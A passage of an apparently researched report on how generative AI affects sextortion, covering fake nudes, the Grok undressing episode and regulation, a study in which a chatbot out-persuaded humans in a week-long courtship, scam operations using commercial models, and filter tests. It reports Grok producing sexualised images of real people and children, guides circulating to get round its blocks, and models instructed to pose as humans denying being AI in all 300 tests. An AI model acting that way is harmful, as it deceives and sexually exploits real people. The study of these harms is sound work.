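Investigators lose even more evidence in two of the paper's other scenarios. A man who secretly films his partner and uploads the video after they separate can be identified from the flat in the background or his own tattoos. If he instead generates the video from her holiday photos, anyone who has seen those photos could have made it. A voyeur who hides a camera in a changing room may leave fingerprints on it or walk past a security camera. If he can alter a picture from his victim's social media instead, he doesn't have to go near the building.

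Wyss and colleagues conclude that generative AI makes offenders harder to identify. Their reasoning is sound, but the sextortion cases that have reached court suggest that other steps often take longer than identification. US prosecutors charged the Ogoshi brothers eight months after Jordan DeMay's death, and bringing them to the United States took another nine months. These cases may understate how hard it is to identify offenders, because cases only reach court when the police have identified someone.

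As far as Wyss and colleagues know, AI has not changed the demand for money, so investigators can still try to trace payments. The five American money mules in the DeMay case exposed themselves by receiving payments. If Elijah's blackmailer was careful to leave few traces in the conversation, the $50 may be the FBI's best lead.

### Can a victim just say it's fake?

One hopeful argument is that synthetic nudes will eventually make sextortion unprofitable. Once everyone knows that anyone can make a fake nude in minutes, people will stop assuming that nude pictures are real, and victims can say that theirs are fake. The Canadian boy could have said this too, even though his picture was real. In the break-even condition, *p*, the chance that a target pays, would fall for every kind of sextortion.

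Denial does work for some people. A New Zealand politician showed Parliament nude pictures of herself that she said she had made with AI within minutes, according to The Washington Stand, a Christian news site. It would be hard to blackmail her with another. But she was an adult who chose when to show the pictures and explained them as she did so, while a teenager who gets a threat at bedtime has had no chance to prepare.

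A boy blackmailed with an AI-generated nude knows that the picture is fake, but his classmates don't, and he has to convince all of them. To get his parents' help, he may have to tell them about the blackmail. The threat also works before anyone else has seen the picture, when he has nobody to deny it to. Even a convincing denial would not have removed the threat to harm Elijah's family.

The limited evidence mostly supports this reply. Desai reports that many of the young people who contacted Cybertip.ca had paid to stop the pictures from spreading. If the Heacocks are right about the pictures, Elijah also paid, and was trying to borrow more, over pictures he knew were fake. The 420 reports to Report Remove in the first half of 2026 came from children who believed that a picture was fake and wanted help anyway. The Internet Watch Foundation, quoted in The Star, wrote that generated pictures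 may be "even as harmful as real images in some cases".

None of this evidence measures how well denial works. Many people may already be ignoring these threats, but a teenager who laughed at the picture and blocked the sender has no reason to call a tipline, so tipline reports overrepresent people who were frightened. The foundation's remark about harm is a judgement rather than a measurement. A proper test would compare how often people pay when the picture is fake and when it is real, and Cybertip.ca's warning doesn't include that comparison.

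The blackmailer can profit even if most of his targets ignore him. As an invented example, suppose that coaxing a picture out of someone takes an hour per target and that 1 target in 50 pays, so he works 50 hours for each payment. If making a fake and sending the threat takes six minutes, he earns as much for his time when only 1 target in 500 pays. (This leaves out the price of the tool and the time he spends haggling.) Nine out of ten of the people who would once have paid could dismiss the picture as a fake without leaving him worse off. But he would threaten 500 people for each one who paid, whereas before he approached 50 and could threaten only those who sent him something. The spammers of 2018, who had no picture at all, also relied on threatening so many people that a few would pay.

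Blackmailers can also use a fake picture to get a real one. A child who sends a real picture to stop a fake one from spreading has given the blackmailer something much harder to deny. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that offenders use fabricated images to force children into further exploitation. The Star reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found a guide, written by and for people who abuse children, that recommended nudifying tools for blackmail. Its author claimed to have successfully blackmailed some 13-year-old girls, though this may be an empty boast.

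## Grok and the "nudify" apps: how fake nudes became cheap

In the last days of 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking the chatbot Grok to undress people in photos. Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, answers publicly from its own X account. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with a short request, and the altered picture appeared in the comments, where the stranger and her followers could see it. 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that Grok would do this, but requests surged around the new year. Nudifying tools had existed for years, but people had to go looking for them, whereas X put one in front of all its users.

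### Counting the pictures

The largest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated in the 11 days from 29 December. It classed about 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies a total of 3 million, or 190 a minute. It also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

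CCDH's broad definition included people in underwear or swimwear, as The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains. Musk reposted generated pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis. CCDH cautioned that it had not looked at the original photos or the requests, or established who had consented (Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*). The 3 million therefore include some jokes and some pictures that people made of themselves.

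Narrower counts were still very high. For *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* (2026), The New York Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper put the total at 1.8 million or more sexualised images of women, at least 41% of everything Grok had posted. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of a separate sample of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. Four in five of those people appeared to be women.

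### What X and the regulators did

X's first step, on 9 January, was to restrict the Grok account's image feature to paying subscribers. But reporters found that free users could still get the same pictures through Grok's website, its phone app and other parts of X (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026).

Within a week X went further and promised that Grok would stop undressing real people wherever the law forbids it, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Engadget reported that the separate Grok app was still doing it. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in CCDH's sample were still online.

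The restrictions still let some images through. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to getting round the blocks circulated openly (Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026)). Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised pictures even when told that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). These checks don't show how many pictures got through, and the number may well have fallen far below 190 a minute. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, put the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million when it filed to go public.

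Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Britain, India and the United States opened investigations. The British regulator, Ofcom, started a formal case against X on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's changes but kept the case open (Ofcom, 2026). According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content, which cover intimate image abuse and child abuse images, and had not yet issued even a provisional finding. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases it can ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers or internet providers to cut off a service.

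The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, but it had produced no outcome by early December. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that X's three annual risk reports never mention Grok, and that one rates the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

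Both laws apply mainly to platforms where people share content. Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok service over illegal images because Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one user in private (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). The DSA covers Grok as part of X but not a stand-alone nudifying app, according to Tech Policy Press's *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

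This gap matters for sextortion because neither law covers tools that give the picture to the user in private, which is what a blackmailer needs. A picture that Grok posts in public comments humiliates the person in it, but it gives a blackmailer little leverage because he can't threaten to reveal what is already public.

### How software undresses a photo

A nudifying tool replaces the clothes in a photo with an invented body. No software can reveal the real one, because the photo doesn't show it. The tool's model has learned from a very large number of pictures how skin, bodies, light and backgrounds usually look together. Many such models start with random noise where the clothes were and turn it, in small steps, into something that fits the rest of the picture. The face, pose and room stay the same, so people recognise the victim.

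The model's guess depends on the pictures it learned from. Ding and colleagues cite a study of DeepNude, a 2019 undressing app that its maker soon withdrew. The app couldn't produce images of men because its training pictures showed only women. A guess can also be slightly wrong, which would explain why the complexion in the pictures of Elijah Heacock looked wrong to his mother.

Before such software existed, a forger had to find a photo of a nude body in a similar pose and light, cut out the victim's face, and blend the edges and skin tones by hand. The face-swapping programs of the late 2010s did the blending automatically, but they still required technical skill and the results were uneven. Beginners went to online forums for help. The best known, MrDeepFakes, grew to more than 650,000 users and also hosted the finished fakes.

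With current models, a user can make a fake nude from one photo in a few minutes. Developers did the difficult part once, when they trained the model, often for innocent purposes such as changing the background of a portrait. Each further picture takes only a little computing time. Forgery, which used to need separate effort for each victim, has become scalable in Herley's terms.

### The businesses behind the apps

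Nudifying services rely on other technology besides an AI model. Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources, including court papers and journalists' investigations, to identify 11 kinds of technology that help people make, find, share or sell fake nudes. Many of these technologies belong to large, ordinary companies.

The figures in the table below come from three of those sources. Indicator, a publication about online deception, audited 85 nudifying websites in 2025. The Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog, searched the Apple and Google app stores in January 2026. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, tracked 34 services in 2023.

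| What the service needs | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| Hosting or content delivery | Amazon and Cloudflare provided it for 62 of 85 websites |
| An easy way to sign in | Google provided it for 53 of 85 websites |
| A place in the app stores | Google carried 55 apps that could undress women, and Apple 47 |
| Visitors | 34 services drew more than 24 million in one month, using advertisements and referral links |

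Operators also need models, and developer platforms host almost 35,000 downloadable variants for making deepfakes, most of them sexual. Ding and colleagues note that the services don't disclose which models they run, so it is hard to trace a fake to the model's developer.

The apps in the two stores had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, or about 17 cents per download. If paying customers spent at least $1 each, no more than one download in six brought in any money. Many users probably never undressed anyone, since some of the apps have other uses. Indicator estimated that the undressing services it studied earned more than $36 million. An earlier study of the market by Cassidy Gibson and colleagues, which Ding and colleagues cite, found that the services accept cryptocurrency as well as cards.

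Even a small price can matter to a blackmailer. Suppose each picture costs him 20 cents and each child who pays sends him $30. Then 1 child in 150 must pay just to cover the cost of the pictures. At $1 a picture, 1 in 30 must pay. If he instead targets adults who pay $500 each, he can cover the cost of $1 pictures even if only 1 in 500 pays. Charging for pictures would therefore most discourage someone who threatens hundreds of children for small sums.

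Ding and colleagues argue that laws against the individuals who make or share fakes can't stop abuse on this scale, and that lawmakers should look at the companies supplying the trade. Their best example is MrDeepFakes, which closed permanently in May 2025 after a company withdrew an essential service. The site's operators also blamed lost data. But Ding and colleagues describe the trade without testing remedies, and they ask researchers to study what happens to the rest of it when one supplier withdraws.

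Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, go further and recommend legal duties for app stores, payment companies, hosts and the registrars that sell web addresses. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. The link was often indirect, since they found manipulated pictures still online for only eight. Another 22 had a page on a "gateway" site, which puts a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudifying tool, so the user doesn't even have to find a photo.

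### Classmates and blackmailers

Much of the evidence about who uses these tools concerns teenagers who know their victims. For *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), the US nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, just before the Grok episode. Of these teenagers, 44% had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated, most of them by accident. About a quarter of that group, or roughly 11% of the full sample, had seen such content showing themselves or someone they knew.

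Eight percent of the teenagers surveyed said they had made AI sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls). Eighteen percent had made it or knew someone who had, and in nearly two thirds of these cases the content showed the teenagers themselves or people they knew. The survey also counted content showing fictional characters or people in revealing clothes, so fewer than 8% had made a nude of a real classmate.

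Another survey, by Chad Steel of George Mason University, found a much higher rate, with 55.3% of 557 American teenagers having created at least one "nudified" image, according to The Jerusalem Post. The two results are too far apart for both to describe American teenagers in general. Supreet Mann, who led the Common Sense research, thinks her own figures may be too low because teenagers are reluctant to admit such things, and some in her focus groups agreed (Fowler, in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes*). But teenagers would have to hide six out of every seven cases to close the gap. Common Sense's figure looks more reliable because its sample was representative.

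In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey made fake nudes of more than 30 girls from the girls' social media photos. The girls had to keep sitting in class with the boys. In Iowa, boys used an undressing website on about 50 classmates. One girl found the boys' glances in the corridors so upsetting that she eventually switched to online school.

None of the survey's main findings concerns extortion. A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate may be curious, want to impress his friends or want to hurt her, and he often harms her by sharing it. A financial blackmailer usually has no connection to the victim and withholds the picture as long as he hopes to be paid. Nudify services are aimed mainly at pictures of women and girls, while the blackmail reports to Britain's Report Remove service come almost entirely from boys. It seems that the market developed to serve other customers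 and that blackmailers then made use of it.

### Safeguards, lawsuits and bans

The developer of a model can remove sexual pictures from its training data, refuse certain requests, or check each finished picture before showing it. None of these safeguards is completely reliable. Ding and colleagues cite research in which models could still generate child abuse images after developers had filtered the training data, because a model can combine things it learned separately. WIRED found that users had got ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to edit ordinary photos of women to show them in bikinis. Still, Grok's output in January shows how much worse the abuse can get when the safeguards are weak.

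App stores can act faster than courts. Apple and Google removed dozens of apps after the Tech Transparency Project's findings reached the press, and NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok. But the companies don't seem to have removed all such apps. Fowler writes that in July San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, wrote to both companies demanding that they take down 13 face-swapping apps that could make sexual deepfakes. Chiu's office had shut down ten nudifying websites by June 2025. Meta has sued the company behind a group of nudifying apps that advertised on its platforms.

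Most American laws on fake nudes punish people who make or share them. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly apply to technology companies, and two of those deal with getting pictures removed. Among the others, Tennessee's prohibits tools "designed for the purpose" of making such material, and the developer of a general chatbot can plausibly say it wasn't designed for that. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of any image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. In May 2026 Minnesota passed a simpler rule that prohibits anyone who runs a website or app from letting users nudify a picture with it.

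The EU now has the broadest ban. It took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It prohibits anyone from selling or using an AI system to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or to make child abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The ban also applies to systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026), so it can cover general chatbots too.

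*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) mentions abuse detection as one acceptable safeguard. Companies will have to wait for more detail because the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

On the afternoon the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudifying sites were still online in the EU, according to research that Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned. The one that seemed to have gone was subject to Estonian law. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. One afternoon is too soon to judge the law, but about five in six visits came from outside the EU, so blocking the sites in the EU would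 leave most of their traffic intact unless the operators or their suppliers gave up altogether. The Commission has started with the suppliers, sending Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they keep nudifying tools from spreading.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had yet to enforce the DSA against X. Her case is strong for Grok's behaviour on X, but the DSA would not have covered the separate apps. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament responsible for the new ban, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers had seen a gap there.

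The British government announced in December 2025 that it would outlaw nudifying tools. Ofcom's case against X rests on the Online Safety Act of 2023, not on the planned ban.

### The models anyone can download

All these measures work by acting on a company. But anyone can download an open-weight model, which its developer has released for people to run on their own computers. After that, no app store can remove it and no payment company can cut it off. After the developer platform Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, 404 Media found that users had saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to another platform. Shultz and colleagues want the EU ban to cover the misuse of such models, but a ban is hard to enforce against someone working alone at home.

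The usual reply is that most people won't go to the trouble of using a downloadable model, and the Grok episode supports it. Such models had been around for years, yet in a few days Grok produced more sexualised images of real people than the New York Times found in other websites' collections. The main change was how little effort it took. A 17-year-old boy in Common Sense's focus groups described the attraction as having "no hurdles or anything you have to jump over". Many teenagers like him would probably give up if they had to install and run a model themselves.

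The reply is weaker for extortionists, who expect to be paid for their trouble and already teach one another. Only one member of a Hustle Kingdom would need to learn to run a downloaded model, and he could then make pictures for everyone else in the house. He would need a suitable computer and some patience, which is more than a free website requires but much less than the days of courtship that blackmailers once put into a single victim. Measures against the easy services will therefore probably prevent more abuse between classmates than blackmail by organised groups. They could still stop a beginner with only a phone, such as Ayomide when he blackmailed the Canadian boy.

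## An experiment on romance scams: can a chatbot do the talking?

A blackmailer with a nudifying tool doesn't need to win a victim's trust, but many blackmailers still coax real pictures out of their victims, which takes conversation. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could write their messages. The best test of how well this works comes from a different crime, romance-baiting, in which scammers court a victim for weeks before proposing a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, researchers interviewed people who had worked in these scams, compared a chatbot with human correspondents, and checked whether existing filters would flag any of the messages.

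### Inside the scam compounds

Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The 87% figure for staff who only chat comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, so other operations may divide the work differently.

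The work is repetitive. New workers get a manual and scripts to copy and paste. They ask each target about age, job, family and investments, and the team drops anyone who seems too poor or too suspicious. Once a target trusts a new worker, the worker must hand the conversation to a senior colleague, who takes the money.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or had it polish their own drafts or translate them into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian. They also routinely used face-swapping software in short video calls meant to prove that the invented person existed. Fewer than 35% described trials in which AI helped one worker answer several victims at once.

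Nobody described a chatbot running a whole courtship. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. A lone blackmailer such as Ayomide has no trafficked workers, so AI only has to cost less than his own time is worth.

### Seven days with two strangers

The researchers recruited 36 adults, mainly from a university community. Four took part in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 22. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online, and that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program built on two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' manuals,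 but kept the conversation platonic.

The program sent short messages with delays and typing mistakes, since instant replies in long, flawless paragraphs would have revealed that it was a chatbot. It also kept notes on earlier days and sometimes wrote first if the volunteer went quiet.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app, which stood in for the fake investment platform. The chatbot persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). In a questionnaire, the volunteers also gave the chatbot higher trust scores. If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust, but small enough to be chance for reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise. The volunteers sent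 the chatbot 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener".

The app result is less certain than the trust scores. The strength of the evidence depends on how many of the four people who installed the human's app also installed the chatbot's. If the two partners were equally persuasive, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four did, and 18% of the time if none did. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the chatbot recommended a productivity app that it had already mentioned two days earlier, so some volunteers may have preferred the second app. Both partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which probably made people more willing to install an app than they would be for a stranger.

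The human partners were not real scammers either. They had neither months of practice nor a quota to meet, so a compound's best workers might have done better. The experiment shows that a chatbot can keep an adult's trust for a week at least as well as a briefly trained person can. That is already worrying, because new workers in the compounds start with little more training.

When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. Some volunteers may also have noticed oddities earlier but dismissed them, as did one who asked the chatbot whether it was an AI and believed its denial. A scam can still succeed if the victim recognizes the chatbot only after paying.

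The researchers also asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic "Are you an AI?" in five different wordings, 20 times per wording. All three models had instructions to pose as a person, and none of the 300 replies disclosed that it came from an AI.

### From weeks to hours

Sextortion can be over within hours, as it was in Jordan DeMay's case, whereas a romance scam takes much longer. The chatbot in the experiment could recall details and send kind messages over a week, which is of little use to a blackmailer who asks for a nude soon after first contact. The volunteers had also agreed to keep talking, so the experiment can't show how many strangers would have ignored the chatbot's first few messages. A blackmailer probably loses many of his targets at that point.

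The experiment makes it more plausible that software could do the talking in the invented example about Ayomide. There, having software talk to the 49 people who would never pay nearly tripled his hourly earnings. A program that 22 adults accepted for a week could probably manage 20 minutes with most people. It could also talk to many of them at once, which matters more to a blackmailer in a hurry than emotional depth does.

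AI translation helps sextortion in almost the same way it helps romance scams. Ayomide could write to a Canadian boy in English without help, but a blackmailer in Côte d'Ivoire or Cambodia may not be able to. Translation also lets blackmailers reach children who speak languages that few scammers know, and who may have heard fewer warnings.

AI would probably save a sextortionist less work in making threats than in getting the picture. In the compounds, senior staff still take the money themselves, because they have to improvise when a victim resists and a mistake can waste weeks of work. A sextortionist loses only hours when a threat fails, so he might be readier to leave the threats to a machine. But he can already paste them from scripts that his friends share, and commercial models have more safeguards against open coercion than against friendly chat.

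### What AI companies have caught

The companies that make chatbots can see some of this misuse directly. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a bot on the messaging app Telegram that was marketed to romance scammers and had more than 10,000 users a month. The bot offered several companies' models, with Claude advertised as the one with high emotional intelligence. It could write replies for different stages of a scam, improve profile pictures, and help scammers target people in the United States, Japan and South Korea. Scammers could rent the whole service inside an app they already used, without knowing how to set up a model.

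Most scammers wanted simpler help from AI. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that networks probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria mainly fitted AI into old methods, using it to translate, write messages and create social media posts. One Cambodian operation had ChatGPT invent detailed biographies for fake investment experts and then continue conversations as those experts. Some scammers also asked it to remove long dashes from its writing, probably because readers associated them with AI.

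By early 2026 at least one group had automated the first part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised to young Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman he wanted and sent him to Telegram, where human workers using ChatGPT pressed him for larger and larger payments. The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI thought the targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded. Even if a chatbot could handle the whole conversation, a blackmailer would still need accounts and a way to reach children.

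In the largest case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In two weeks of April 2026, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 real users and sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per user. If a person needed 30 seconds for each message, the work would take nearly 20,000 hours, or about 250 people working full time for those two weeks. The studio still hired people to make live video calls and follow users on social media, and mixed them in with the AI personas at about one person for every three personas.

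The insiders had said that AI was too expensive for this sort of work, but the studio made money differently from a sextortionist. Its users bought in-app coins to keep chatting, so even a conversation that led nowhere could bring in revenue. A sextortionist earns nothing from people who never pay, so conversations have to be cheaper before automating them is worthwhile.

Anthropic also caught hackers who used Claude to steal companies' data and then demanded payment not to leak it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the conversational scam closest to extortion, in which scammers in Cambodia used ChatGPT to pose as police officers and tell people they had to pay fines for serious crimes. The same network ran romance and investment scams, and OpenAI notes that such groups switch readily between types of fraud. They could presumably switch to sextortion too, as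 some scam compounds already have.

None of these reports describes a case of sextortion. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) lists ways people have tried to misuse ChatGPT to sexualise children, and blackmail is not among them. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* states that criminals use AI to fake images for financial sextortion and to write grooming messages at scale, but gives no example of either. In 2018, spammers fully automated a form of sextortion using a fixed text and a bluff, but there is no documented case of a chatbot carrying out sextortion by conversation, from the first greeting to the payment.

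Someone may still have done it. Anthropic publishes only its most notable cases, and neither company can see what people do with downloaded models.

### Spotting extortion in a conversation

In two of these cases, the company started from an outside tip. An independent researcher led Anthropic to the Telegram bot, and WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to the Cambodian network. The messages can look innocent. In the dating-app case, the studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange showed that users were paying and believed they were talking to a real person.

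*Love, Lies, and Language Models* measured how well filters work on such conversations. The study used GPT-4.1 to write 250 week-long examples of romance-baiting, and human experts reviewed 40% of them for realism. It added 250 examples each of tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chats, then ran three companies' filters on every message. A conversation counted as flagged if any of its messages set off a filter.

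| Type of conversation | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers put the true detection rate for romance-baiting at zero, because every flag was for a harmless message. OpenAI's filter, for example, flagged an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. A long conversation is more likely to be wrongly flagged, because it contains more messages. These conversations had 30 to 50 messages a day for a week, so a filter that wrongly flagged one message in 1,300 would flag nearly a fifth of the conversations.

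The tax scams are the better guide to sextortion, since they were short, urgent and threatening. Llama Guard's result suggests that a filter could recognise a blackmailer's threats fairly well, although the researchers didn't test this. The blackmailer already has the picture by the time the threats start, but a warning might still stop the victim from paying or lead them to ask for help.

Catching the scammer earlier means looking at how the conversation develops. The researchers suggest looking for intimacy that grows unusually fast and then turns to money. For sextortion, other signs could be a quick request for a nude picture or a move to another app, but plenty of real teenage flirtations include one or both. After a move, the first company can't see the rest of the conversation, which is often on an encrypted app where no company can read it.

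OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends that companies use AI to flag suspicious conversations, have a person review them before reporting anyone, and send investigators enough of the chat to make its meaning clear. It gives no figures for how accurate such a system would be, and reviewers could keep up only if it were accurate enough.

Suppose a platform carries 10 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them involve extortion (both figures are invented). A filter that did as well as Llama Guard on tax scams would catch 976 of the 1,000. If it also flagged 0.4% of the remaining 9,999,000, it would raise nearly 40,000 false alarms, and only about 1 in 42 flagged conversations would involve extortion. Checking every flagged conversation for two minutes would take about 170 people working eight-hour days. For even half of the flagged conversations to involve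 extortion, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations.

This experiment can't show whether Llama Guard meets that standard. Its 0.4% false alarm rate comes from one conversation out of 250, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.2%. In the example, that range means 1,000 to 220,000 false alarms a day. A tester would need to run about 30,000 ordinary chats without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. The chats should also come from real teenagers, who insult, tease and flirt with each other in ways that GPT-4.1's examples may not capture.

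The tolerable number of false alarms also depends on what the alarm does. If it shows the user a private warning that blackmailers often ask for pictures in this way, 40,000 mistakes among 10 million conversations do little harm. If it sends a teenager's messages to a stranger for review, or reports someone to the police, the same error rate is much harder to defend.

Potential victims can also use chatbots to detect some scams themselves. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to carry them out. A boy too ashamed to show a threatening message to his parents might show it to a chatbot, but he would have to think of it while the messages were still arriving.

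## Stealerium and the South Korean camera break-ins: recording without being there

An offender can also get real pictures of people without contacting them, by taking over a camera they already own, such as a laptop webcam or an internet-connected camera installed at home to watch a baby or a pet. The offender can record from another country, and the victim has no suspicious friend request to remember afterwards.

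### A word list and a webcam

Stealerium is an infostealer, a program that copies passwords and other valuable data from an infected computer and sends them to whoever planted it. Its source code appeared in 2022 on the code-sharing site GitHub, free to download "for educational purposes only". *Not Safe for Work*, a September 2025 analysis by the security company Proofpoint, describes an unusual feature that checks the titles of pages open in the victim's browser against a list of words associated with pornography. If one matches, Stealerium takes a screenshot and a webcam photo.

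This is ordinary automation, based on a word list that the criminal can edit. No AI looks at the page or the photo, so a news article with one of the words in its title would presumably trigger the camera too, and the photo might show only an empty chair. Someone still has to look through the photos for one that would frighten the person in it.

Criminals spread Stealerium by email. Between May and August 2025, Proofpoint saw campaigns that ranged from a couple of hundred messages to tens of thousands. In one, the senders posed as a Canadian charity asking for a quote, and in another as a travel agency with a booking request. In a third, they told recipients that someone was suing them and gave a court date 13 days away. Anyone who opened the attachment risked installing the program. Some of the emails had sexual themes, but most of those Proofpoint describes used business pretexts. Many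 of the infected computers were probably work computers, because of these pretexts and because the targets included hotels, schools and finance companies.

Blackmail may have been a sideline, since Stealerium also copies card numbers, cryptocurrency wallets, private chats and everything the victim types. Group-IB, another security company, has studied a closely related program called Phantom Stealer, which its makers sell as part of a toolkit. It reports that criminals trade the data such programs collect and use it to break into companies, which they then defraud or hold to ransom. If the stolen passwords alone bring in enough to pay for a campaign, the webcam photos add almost nothing to its cost. A blackmailer could also use the stolen emails and chats to find people the victim knows and threaten to send them a photo.

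Proofpoint writes that criminals "likely later used" the pictures for sextortion, but it names no victim, demand or payment. Its evidence comes from the emails and the program's code, which would not show what a criminal did with a photo afterward. Criminals have distributed a tool that can take such pictures, but there is no documented case of anyone completing an extortion with them.

### The same threat as a bluff

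The spammers of 2018 claimed to have secretly recorded their recipients, which Stealerium can actually do. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues sorted the spammers' emails into 35 campaigns, each with its own story. In one, the hacker said he belonged to an international group. In another, he blamed his nationality for his poor grammar. A Czech version claimed that he controlled the recipient's email account, and cited as proof that the message seemed to come from the recipient's own address. A spammer can forge a sender's address without getting into the account.

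About half of the emails quoted a password, and four campaigns used the recipient's phone number instead. The spammers didn't demand more from people whose passwords they had, but they asked for an average of $745 in English and $249 in Spanish. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. The spammers probably learned little from the different prices, because they reused Bitcoin addresses across campaigns and so couldn't easily tell which email had brought in a payment.

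The spammers received about 2,300 payments, averaging almost $580. To estimate their profit, Paquet-Clouston and colleagues assumed that the spammers rented a botnet, a network of infected computers that can send spam, at $10,000 a month for 100 million emails. Over 11 months, the spammers would have spent $110,000 and kept nearly $1.2 million.

That budget would buy 1.1 billion emails, which would mean one payment for every 480,000 sent. At a hundredth of a cent per email, the spammers would have broken even with one payment in 5.8 million. The number of emails is an assumption, so the success rate is a rough guess. An earlier study of pharmacy spam found 28 sales from 350 million emails, or one in 12.5 million. At that rate, the blackmail emails would have earned less than half the cost of the botnet.

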